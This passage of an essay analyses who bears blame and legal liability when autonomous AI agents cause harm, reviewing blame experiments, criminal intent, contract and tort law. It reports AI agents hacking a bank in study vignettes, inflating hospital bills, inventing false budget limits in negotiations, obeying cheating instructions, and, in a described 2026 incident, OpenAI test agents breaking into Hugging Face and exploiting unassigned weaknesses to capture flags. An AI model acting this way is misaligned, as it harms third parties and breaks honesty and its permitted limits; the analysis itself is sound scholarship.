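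*The Accountability Horizon* lists Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders among the philosophers who favour frameworks that don't centre on humans, which would widen the range of who or what can be held responsible. Counting a machine among the responsible parties might describe such cases better, but it wouldn't give the family what they want if Sparrow is right that punishment requires suffering. The paper also lists Goetze's proposal of vicarious responsibility, in which people answer for a machine because their lives and work are closely bound up with it. Parents do something like this when they apologise and pay for a window their child broke, even though they supervised the child properly. Sparrow says that the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who is responsible and why the person died. A developer or deployer who was not at fault can still give them an explanation,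 pay for the harm and change the system.

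## How do people divide blame between a person and a machine?

Juries, employers and the public assign blame for autonomous actions even though philosophers disagree about who deserves it. To find out whom people blame, psychologists write short stories about a harm, change a detail between versions, and compare how readers rate the characters.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five such studies with adults in the UK and the US. In the basic story, a user named Henry asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides that the best way is to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank. Participants rated Henry and the AI separately, so both could score high. They used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate how far each had caused the loss, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen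 it. In the first study, 50 people gave the AI a mean blame rating of 78.4 and Henry a mean of 45. When they explained their answers, they most often mentioned what each party intended or could foresee (26% of responses), followed by autonomy (20%) and whether a moral rule was broken (18%).

### Who chose the hacking

The second study, with about 160 people, varied who set the goal and the means. One group read that Henry told the AI to make money by breaking into accounts at this bank. Another read his original vague request. In the last version, Henry only mentioned wanting to fund a political campaign, and the AI decided by itself that money would increase its influence. The third study, with 160 new participants, swapped the roles in the first two versions, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking.

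| Who gave the instruction | What it asked for | Who hacked the bank | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry | Money, by hacking the bank | AI | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Henry | Money | AI | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Nobody | Nothing, as the AI set its own goal | AI | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| AI | Money, by hacking the bank | Henry | 87.1 | 57.3 |
| AI | Money | Henry | 93.9 | 25.9 |

Henry's blame fell by 37 points and the AI's rose by 26 when he left the means to the AI. Letting the AI set the goal as well did not significantly change blame further. Participants apparently cared much more about who had picked the harmful means than about who had wanted the money. However, the version with the explicit order also called Henry a "malicious user", so the difference in his blame may partly reflect his malice as well as the more specific instruction. A story in which he specifies a lawful method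 that goes wrong would separate these effects.

Strangely, Henry got almost 50 points even though he had asked for nothing. Readers may have blamed him because the story presents his conversation with the AI as the trigger for the hack. They may also have been reluctant to leave the only human in the story without blame.

The role swap shows that people judged Henry more harshly than the AI for doing the same thing. As the hacker, Henry got 20 points more than the AI did in that role after a vague request, and 40 points more after an explicit order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a machine as bound by its instructions but a man as able to refuse a criminal order.

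The fourth study, also with 160 people, makes it less likely that people who blame an AI really mean the company that made it. The study added a developer to the story. In the version with the explicit order, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. If participants had been blaming the AI in place of its developer, the AI's blame should have dropped once they could blame the developer directly. It barely changed, at 49.2, while the developer got 77.8 and Henry 87.5.

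In the version with the vague request, the developer had not done enough safety testing. The AI's blame was again similar, at 68.5, but Henry's was 36.4, about 13 points lower than in the second study. The drop is more surprising because the new story also faulted him for leaving the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly for ignoring test results and for not doing enough tests.

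The fifth study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out on the model's directions. After the vague request, participants gave the tool 79.3 points of blame, the model 69.9 and Henry 28.2. The rating scales did not force Henry's score down, and he had done exactly what he did in the second study. A company could therefore reduce the blame people give its users by describing its product as several interacting components, without changing the product. Participants also blamed the tool more than the model, although the model had planned the hack and is where someone trying to prevent another would look first.

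### When the other member of the team is an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four studies with 1,801 people, participants held a human more responsible for a mistake when that person's teammate was an AI than when it was another human.

All the stories are about a two-member team that handles loans at a bank. An audit finds the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing shows which member made it. In the second study, 602 people used sliders to divide responsibility between a human employee and a teammate, either another human or an AI, with 50 meaning an even split. When the team had falsified clients' financial information, the employee's share was about 51 with a human teammate and 65 with an AI. When the team had put the wrong file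 numbers on applications, the shares were 54 and 65.

People also accepted more responsibility alongside an AI when they imagined being on the team themselves. In the fourth study, they took 55.6 points of responsibility when paired with an AI and 45.3 when paired with a colleague. People usually protect themselves when something goes wrong, and these participants did so a little, since they gave a stranger called Jo 64.1 and 55.1 points in the same situations. The difference between the AI and colleague pairings was smallest in the first study, at 47.8 against 40.8.

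Nyilasy and colleagues think people see the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to act independently of its role and instructions. Ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect in the second study. Ratings of the AI's mental abilities, such as telling right from wrong, did not account for the effect in the fourth study. The evidence about autonomy is only suggestive, because participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. A better test would be to tell some participants that the AI could overrule its human teammate.

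The two sets of findings are compatible. Carro and Lagnado's readers knew from the story who had chosen the hacking. The loan stories didn't specify this, and participants seem to have assumed that the human had made more of the decisions. The comparisons also differ. Nyilasy and colleagues compare a human who works with an AI to a human who works with another human, while Carro and Lagnado mostly compare the human with the AI. When Carro and Lagnado put a person and an AI in the same role, they also find that people judge the person more harshly.

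Dividing Henry's blame by the total roughly converts Carro and Lagnado's ratings into shares. Henry gets 65% of the blame after the explicit order and 40% after the vague request. The 65% is about the same as the human's share in the loan stories that participants judged from outside. People who don't know what an AI decided may treat it much like one that was following orders, though the two harms are so different that the match could be a coincidence.

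If this is right, public blame after a real incident will depend heavily on what the records show and when they come out. Until people know whether a human or the machine chose the harmful step, they will tend to suspect the nearest human. If a log then shows that the machine acted autonomously, much of the blame could shift to the machine.

### Drivers and their cars

Earlier research on automated cars found some of this. Awad et al. (2020) asked people about crashes in which a car with two drivers, each either a human or a machine, kills a pedestrian. The main driver steers, and the second driver watches and can step in. In one kind of crash, the main driver is on a safe course, but the second driver steps in and swerves into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in.

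When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver far more than the other, by 64 points out of 100 in the first study (786 people). Whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. In the second study, a machine driving alone scored 75.6 for failing to avoid the pedestrian, compared with 59.5 when a human was the second driver and 48.5 when the machine was the second driver. The scores combine blame with causal responsibility and count the car and its manufacturer together.

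The difference in blame between human and machine was much smaller in some of the later studies. It was under 4 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and under 3 points in the largest study, which had 2,000 people. The difference was consistently in the same direction, but its size depended on the case. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with faulty driving software, and suggest that federal law should set the safety standards instead.

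Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which people blamed the machine less than the human when the two shared control and both made mistakes. The 2021 study instead compared an automated vehicle with a person driving a car.

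A later paper by Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) states its finding in its title, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. They argue that it is unreasonable to expect drivers to stay vigilant while the car does most of the driving and then to take over immediately when it fails. If they are right, many people blame drivers who lacked the control that blame requires.

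Experiments on how people assign blame can't decide who deserves it. Carro and Lagnado say that their results "run counter to the so-called responsibility gap", because participants still held humans responsible when the AI had chosen the means. But philosophers who believe in such gaps think that no one deserves the blame. They can accept that people will blame someone anyway, which is why Danaher worries about scapegoats. The experiments do challenge anyone who thinks that the facts about who is responsible depend on the practice of holding people responsible. However, that practice includes people correcting their first reactions, which a single rating doesn't capture.

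### What happens when jurors can't blame the machine

Jurors may blame an AI, but current law doesn't let a court assign fault to one. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign that blame. They taught 199 Americans what legal fault means and had each judge two of four accidents. In one accident, an AI system deletes data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't bear fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

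In the first round, 36% of participants assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Participants who judged the data loss or a leaked manuscript, where the deployer had contributed to the harm, were more likely to do so than those who judged a voice-cloning scam or a harmful diet plan. Those who attributed more of a mind to everyday AI systems were, at most, slightly more likely to blame the AI. One participant who blamed the AI for deleting files added that "it can only do that if the parameters from the deployer allow it to."

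In the first round, three participants gave the same answers about the manuscript, assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then differed in what they did with the AI's 15%.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | What happened to the AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | All of it went to the deployer |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | Everyone's share grew in proportion |
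| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | The victim and the user got more than all of it |

Of the 97 answers that had given the AI any blame, 73% moved some of it to the victim or the user. That figure counts P099 as shifting blame, which makes sense only if a deployer ought to answer for everything its AI does. If the neutral result is for the remaining shares of blame to grow in proportion, the rate is 27%. This rate better measures how often people turned against the victim or the user, but it may still be too high because the study had no group that answered the same question twice. Some of the 27% may have changed their minds for other reasons.

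The result is still worrying for victims, because in many courts a larger share of fault means less compensation. In the last part of the study, some participants learned rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on who pays. Under one such rule, a victim with half the fault or more gets nothing. Few answers crossed a threshold after participants learned about it (10 of 258, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had not been told about the thresholds). One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make the deployer liable for the user's share too, assuming that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the story contained no such promise.

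The participants read a paragraph and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then argue with one another. The study is therefore better evidence of the opinions people might bring into a jury room than of the verdict they would reach. Its stories concern accidents, which may be one reason fewer participants blamed the AI than in the bank-hacking studies.

### Does delegating make people less honest?

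Experiments can also show what people do when a machine can act for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of cheating. Participants see ten die rolls and report each result. For each roll, they earn the number they report in cents, so anyone who reports a 6 every time earns the most.

In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how participants instructed the program.

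| How the person delegated | What the person set | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Each report | 95% |
| By explicit rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By training examples | One of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or always 6 | About 50% |
| By a general goal | A dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

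A second study, with 801 people, allowed participants to choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by most people's wish to think of themselves as honest. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has written a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit has stated none and can tell herself that the program worked out the rest. The researchers call this plausible deniability. This accounts well for the low honesty rates with examples and goals, but not for the fall in honesty from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. They also asked participants about their moral emotions, but the answers showed no clear pattern, so the explanation rests mainly on what people did.

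The study's measure of honesty exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have looked dishonest six times out of seven. The researchers also compared the numbers the programs would report, and their main findings held. This comparison doesn't depend on an arbitrary line between honest and dishonest settings, but careless choices would have raised the reported numbers too.

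The results were less dramatic when people gave instructions in ordinary language, which is how they usually instruct today's AI agents. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a language model. About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, a similar share to that with explicit rules, even though the writers were free to be vague. People didn't ask the machine to cheat significantly more than they asked the human. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans to declare 85.0%.

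The bigger difference was that the language models obeyed instructions to cheat more often than people did. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The language models followed about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Those models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding a flat prohibition on the specific kind of cheating to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' obedience the most.

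Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. The same paper describes an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, without AI, in which people tended to choose human delegates who would give away the least money. When Köbis and colleagues let participants select an agent by its past reports, the participants also preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. People have long been tempted to have others act dishonestly for them, and machines make this easier and more widely available.

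Vague instructions may also tempt users who want a dishonest result, because naming only the goal can bring them less blame. Carro and Lagnado's Henry got 37 points less blame for asking for money than for ordering the hack. But no experiment here measured both effects in the same people, and Henry may never have imagined a crime. A user who hopes the AI will cheat could type the same words as one who never thought of it.

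## What happens when the law asks what someone intended or knew?

If two users ask an AI for quick money and it robs a bank, criminal law is supposed to treat the user who hoped for a robbery very differently from the one who never imagined a crime. Most crimes combine a prohibited act with a mental element. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law in many American states, divides this element into four levels. A person acts with purpose if he wants the result, and with knowledge if he is practically certain it will happen. He is reckless if he is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if he should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't. The user who hoped for a robbery acted with purpose, while the other was at most negligent, which isn't enough for most serious crimes.

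Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can't observe intentions, so they infer them from what people do. A jury might convict the first user because he had earlier asked which banks had weak security. Autonomous actions cause a different problem, because even complete evidence may show that no person had the harmful step in mind.

An article on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' commentary, gives the example of a struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to assign billing codes to its treatments, invoice the government, maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months, the agent infers that the hospital needs more money and begins using codes that inflate the bills. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but only for someone who acts "knowingly and willfully". Knowingly means being aware of the facts, and willfully means also being aware that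 the conduct is illegal. The article concludes that the people at the hospital were negligent at worst.

That conclusion depends on what the managers saw. Courts treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it, a doctrine called wilful blindness. A manager could therefore be guilty if he suspected fraud when receipts jumped for no medical reason and told his staff not to look into it. A manager who never read the figures would have been careless but not wilfully blind.

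Prosecuting the hospital itself might not be easier. A company usually commits a crime through an employee who has the required mental state. Some American courts have combined what several employees knew, while others require that a specific employee had wrongful intent. Combining their knowledge wouldn't help here, because no employee knew any part of the scheme.

### Crimes committed through someone else

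In 1840 English judges upheld the murder conviction of Catherine Michael, who had given a nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her it was medicine for Michael's baby. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby some, and the baby died. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, a person who uses an unwitting human being to commit a crime is as guilty as if she had performed the act herself.

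The same reasoning applies easily to machines, since a machine is at least as innocent as a five-year-old. Michael's case also shows that someone who intends a harm can be guilty even if it happens in a way she didn't plan. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign could therefore be guilty of break-ins whose technical details they left to Claude. But the person must still have intended the harm. If Michael had honestly believed the bottle contained medicine, she would not have been a murderer, however the baby came to drink it.

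In 2010, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models of criminal liability for AI. The first, perpetration through another, applies the doctrine of innocent agency to a machine used as the instrument. Under this model, a programmer who designs a factory robot to burn down the factory at night commits the arson.

Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model covers people who didn't intend the crime. In his example, an autopilot is programmed to protect its mission, and when the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, it treats him as a threat and kills him. If a reasonable programmer would have foreseen this, Hallevy would hold the programmer liable, but only for a crime that requires no more than negligence. He is stricter with people who planned a different crime. Suppose someone tells an agent to steal a hospital's data, and it also shuts down the hospital's computers.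 If the shutdown was a natural and probable consequence of the theft, Hallevy would hold the thief guilty of the shutdown as though he had intended it. The Model Penal Code rejects this rule even for human accomplices, because the rule punishes people for an intention they didn't have.

Under Hallevy's direct liability model, the machine itself is guilty. He defines knowledge as taking in and processing information about the facts, and intention as acting towards a goal, so a machine could have both. Deletion would replace the death penalty, and a period of shutdown would replace prison. Gervais and Nay object that punishment only makes sense for an entity that people can blame and sanction in a morally meaningful way. They add that an agent can reappear in another form. Deleting the purchasing agent, for example, would leave the same model running for every other customer. The model's developer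 could repair it by retraining it, which doesn't require a conviction.

### Did anyone intend to enter Hugging Face's computers?

At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested taking any of the long reports on the OpenAI incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". This shows that the agents' acts were of a kind the law forbids, but the substitution also adds the mental element, because an employee who did these things would have known what he was doing. Ohm acknowledged that autonomous systems raise hard questions for criminal laws that depend on human intent, and he asked Congress for new laws (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

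The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) identifies the parts that might apply to the break-in.

| Offence | Mental element |
|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation |
| Computer fraud | Access with intent to defraud |
| Damage by sending code | Knowingly sending the code and intending the damage |
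| Reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation, and recklessness about the damage |

Cohen and colleagues consider reckless damage a plausible charge. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk by running the test with some safeguards turned off and a restricted connection to the outside world. However, recklessness is enough only for the damage part of the charge, and the prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The published evidence contains no instruction to enter Hugging Face's systems.

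Cohen and colleagues cite two earlier cases as guidance for AI, but in both the defendant intended the access and was surprised by the damage. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program he had written to enter other people's computers. It copied itself across a network of university, government and military computers and, without further direction from him, did far more damage than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a car owner sued Porsche over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage. Porsche had meant to send the update to the car, and the court found that the owner had adequately alleged the required intent. OpenAI's staff, on the available evidence, intended neither the access nor the damage.

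Specialists quoted in the press mostly doubt that a criminal case would succeed. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not pursue a CFAA charge under the current statute. Under department policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time about the facts that made the access unauthorised. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah says in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (eNCA, 2026) that courts haven't had to consider the mental state of anything that isn't human and probably aren't ready to.

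Ryan Calo of the University of Washington also thinks a criminal case would be unlikely to succeed. He told the same outlet that the company would have to be "at least reckless", meaning substantially certain that the crime would occur and willing to go ahead anyway. His definition is demanding, because near certainty is closer to what the Model Penal Code calls knowledge. Under the Code's definition of recklessness, awareness of a substantial and unjustifiable risk would be enough, and the monitoring alert in June would help to prove that awareness. But meeting this easier test still wouldn't show that the access was intentional.

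The Justice Department's test may become easier to meet as incidents accumulate. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents could behave this way. He is right that repeated break-ins make the risk harder to deny, but it is less clear that they give a company knowledge of the next one. Suppose each test run has a one-in-1,000 chance of ending in a break-in. A company that does 5,000 independent runs has a probability of 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%, of causing at least one. The company can be almost certain that a break-in will happen without knowing which run will cause it or who the victim will be. Similarly, a firm that builds enough skyscrapers can be almost sure that a worker will die, but courts don't usually treat it as having knowingly killed him.

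Civil claims have a lower standard of proof, but they don't avoid the problem of proving intent or knowledge. The CFAA allows victims to sue only over a violation of the act, so Hugging Face would still have to prove that the access was intentional. Its chief executive said on July 31 that it would not take legal action for now. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The California law covers people who cause a computer to be accessed as well as those who access it themselves. It therefore fits OpenAI's role better, but it still requires them to act knowingly.

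An executive order of June 2, 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but not what they have to prove. Congress could change those requirements. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

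### Whose knowledge counts in a contract?

Private thoughts matter much less in contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed a paper selling his farm and later said it was a joke. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. American statutes on electronic contracts allow a program to form a binding contract that no person reviews. Gervais and Nay explain that the decision to use the program for transactions supplies the necessary intention. An order for paper can therefore bind the office manager's company even if nobody there chose the seller.

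What someone knew matters when the other party has made a mistake. In Singapore, as in England, a buyer who knows that a price is an error generally can't hold the seller to it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to apply this rule to a sale made by two computer programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set prices from other orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, a co-founder of B2C2 who wrote the software, gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine stopped its program from placing new orders, which left fewer orders on the exchange. Quoine's software then flagged some customers who had traded with borrowed money as no longer having enough collateral. It bought ether on their behalf at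 the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. The programs had no beliefs, and no one at B2C2 had watched the trades take place. As Solicitors Journal summarises the decision, the majority looked to the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, when he wrote the program, and to anything he learned before the trades. They asked whether he knew that only someone acting by mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to exploit such mistakes. The evidence was that he had not, so B2C2 won on the contract. As a separate reason for the same result, the majority held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would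 work, not about the terms of the contracts.

The majority relied on the software being deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. Boonen had decided in advance what the software would do when prices were missing, so it made sense to ask why. But this method works when a person wrote the rule that produced the step, and determinism doesn't guarantee that. A language model that always picks its most probable word is deterministic too, yet no programmer decided what it would do about a strange price.

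Suppose a stationery seller's pricing program misplaces a decimal point and offers 80 reams for $3.90 instead of $390, and a company's automated purchasing agent orders them. The agent's developer never considered suspicious prices, the IT department's procedure doesn't mention them, and the office manager was at lunch. If the court looks only for a person who knew about the error, it will find no one, and the company can keep the paper at that price, which it couldn't do if a human buyer had noticed the error. Companies would then have a reason to leave their agents unsupervised.

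Jonathan Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, had a better method for such cases. He asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. Such a trader would have recognised at once that something had gone badly wrong. This test can be applied even if no person watched the trades or wrote the rule the machine followed.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which the United Nations' trade law commission offers to countries as a basis for legislation, takes a similar approach. It lets the parties agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't avoid the attribution merely because the result was unexpected. However, the other party can't rely on the action if the person using the system could not reasonably have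 expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Any buyer should realise that a price of $3.90 is an error, so the seller could escape the sale if it could not reasonably have expected its program to misplace the decimal point. The model law is less clear about mistakes that only a machine would notice. Suppose the seller's program quotes $290 instead of $390. A person would see an ordinary discount, but the purchasing agent infers from thousands of past prices that this must be an error. Whether the buying company "could reasonably be expected to have known" depends on whether the agent's inference counts as something the company knew.

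### Attributing intention without creating a person

Gervais and Nay argue that a court can treat a machine's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or company behind the machine. They regard intention in law as a tool for allocating responsibility, and point out that courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. They would consider, among other factors, whether the system chose its own means and whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles. Under this approach, a court could count the agent's inference about the $290 price as the company's knowledge.

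They tested current agents for these features in two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a working server while the researchers introduced missing components, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. Nobody told them to bluff, but they invented budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms.

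The first result is weak evidence of intention, since a guided missile also keeps adjusting its course towards a target. Fifty attempts at one programming task also can't show how agents behave over several days on other work. The negotiation result is more useful because it identifies a practical problem with applying fraud law, which usually requires someone to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is true. A salesman who invents a budget limit knows that he invented it. If a company's agent invents one, a customer who relies on the lie may find that no person at the company knew of it. Attributing the agent's conduct to the company would give the customer a remedy.

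One objection is that this effectively makes the machine a legal person. Gervais and Nay reply that attribution applies to one legal question at a time, while a legal person generally has rights and duties across the law. If a court attributes the negotiating agent's lie to the company, the company pays, and the agent gains no right to own property or to sue. Their reply is a good one, because employers are already liable for many wrongs that their employees commit at work, and that doesn't give the employees any new legal status.

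A more serious problem is that the approach does not extend to criminal law, where intention matters most. Gervais and Nay reject attributing criminal intent to a machine. They prefer to ask whether people were reckless in deploying it, and they suggest new offences for creating an unjustifiable risk, which could apply even if no harm followed. That would cover a company that knowingly tested dangerous agents without adequate barriers. But guilt would still depend on what people knew, so someone who was careless but unaware of the risk would not be guilty.

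### Judging people by objective standards

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) take the opposite approach in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that AI programs have no intentions but still create risks, and that laws based on intention could give the programs' users immunity. As Mondaq quotes them, the law should hold AI agents, and "the people and companies that employ them", to objective standards. An objective standard compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. In the hospital example, a court would ask whether a careful hospital would have checked the billing codes, without needing to find anyone who knew they were false.

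This has the advantage that investigators can often establish what a company tested, which permissions it granted and which warnings it received. A court can judge the machine's conduct by an objective standard, as Ayres and Balkin propose, and still punish a person who deliberately used it to commit a crime. Applying only the objective standard would treat a user who hoped for a bank robbery like one who never imagined it, although the first is much more to blame.

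The proposal works less well for conduct that is wrong only because of the intention behind it. Mondaq's article gives the example of a small trading firm whose agent learned from an edition of the federal code published before the explicit ban on spoofing. Spoofing means trying to move the market price by placing a bid or offer while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts. Traders also cancel orders for legitimate reasons, such as a change in the news, and these cancellations can look identical to spoofing.

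An objective rule could limit how often or how quickly traders cancel their orders, but it would also catch honest traders who react fast. A court could instead ask whether the firm took reasonable care to prevent spoofing, though it would still have to decide whether the agent had spoofed. If the agent's log shows a plan to place a large bid, wait for the price to rise and then cancel, the natural way to decide is to treat that plan as an intention.

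## When is someone liable although nobody meant the harm?

People who sue over an accident rarely have to prove that anyone intended harm. Tort law, the part of civil law that covers wrongs such as careless driving, gives them several other grounds for claiming compensation.

| Basis of liability | What the victim has to show | Does it matter that no person set the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Only as evidence of what that person could have foreseen |
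| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | No, but a harmful step doesn't always mean the product was defective |
| Employer's liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of the job | Not if an employee took the step, but an AI agent isn't an employee |
| Strict liability | An unusually dangerous activity caused the harm | No |

### What a careful company would have paid for

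In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. He reasoned that failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) times the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose the office manager's company places 2,000 orders a year through its purchasing agent. Having an employee confirm each order would cost 50 cents in staff time, or $1,000 a year. Without confirmation, each order has a 0.1% chance of a $2,000 mistake, so the expected loss is 2,000 × 0.001 × $2,000, or $4,000 a year. Under Hand's formula, skipping the confirmation is careless. The result is the same whether the mistakes come from badly written instructions or from steps that no person set.

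This assumes that confirmation catches every mistake. If it doesn't, it is worth $1,000 only if it catches more than a quarter of them. The manager's approval of the $390 payment would not have caught the mistake, since her screen didn't show the cancellation. A better precaution would be to ask only before the agent changes or ends a contract. At 100 such orders a year, this would cost $50. A victim's lawyers look for cheap precautions like this one because leaving them out is the hardest to excuse.

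A careless company isn't always liable to someone else. In the paper example, the company lost its own money. It might sue the agent's developer for negligence, but American courts often refuse such claims when the loss is purely financial and the parties could have dealt with the risk in their contract. If the agent had destroyed a neighbouring firm's property, the same calculation would help the neighbour's case.

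### What if nobody could have foreseen the mistake?

Hand's formula uses the probability that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand. Confirming every order is worth its $1,000 cost if the chance of a mistake is above one in 4,000. If careful testing would have suggested a chance of one in 20,000, the expected loss would have seemed to be only $200 a year, and the company could reasonably have skipped the confirmations. It would not have been negligent even if the true chance turned out to be one in 1,000. The victim would then bear the loss, unless another basis of liability applied.

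A company that did no testing can't defend itself by saying it didn't know about a risk that reasonable care would have revealed. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) identifies foreseeability as a central obstacle to applying existing tort law to AI, since companies often say they can't know how a system reached a harmful decision. Courts can overcome much of this obstacle because a defendant usually has to foresee only the type of harm, such as an agent with a full login making an expensive change to an account.

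The Hugging Face break-in would be a good test of this approach. OpenAI staff had helped write the May 2026 paper that introduced ExploitGym, the set of security exercises the agents were working on. According to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, by the software developer Laurie Voss, the paper reported that the model GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, which are hidden pieces of text that prove an attack worked. Only 120 counted, because the model captured the other 90 by exploiting a weakness other than the assigned one. OpenAI's usual safety filters blocked every exploit attempt when the researchers turned them back on, but OpenAI ran its July tests with safeguards reduced.

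Some commentators defend OpenAI by comparing the test to a crash test with the brakes removed. The comparison is fair for the filters, since a model's full hacking ability can't be tested if filters block the hacking. But engineers who remove the brakes also keep the car off public roads. The stronger negligence claim would therefore concern the barriers around the test and the decision not to stop after the June alert. Attacking the wrong weakness inside a test is still quite different from breaking into another company, so OpenAI could argue that the paper didn't make the break-in foreseeable. The next company will find that argument harder to make, as Ryan Calo told eNCA and as the law firm Mishcon de Reya predicts in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*.

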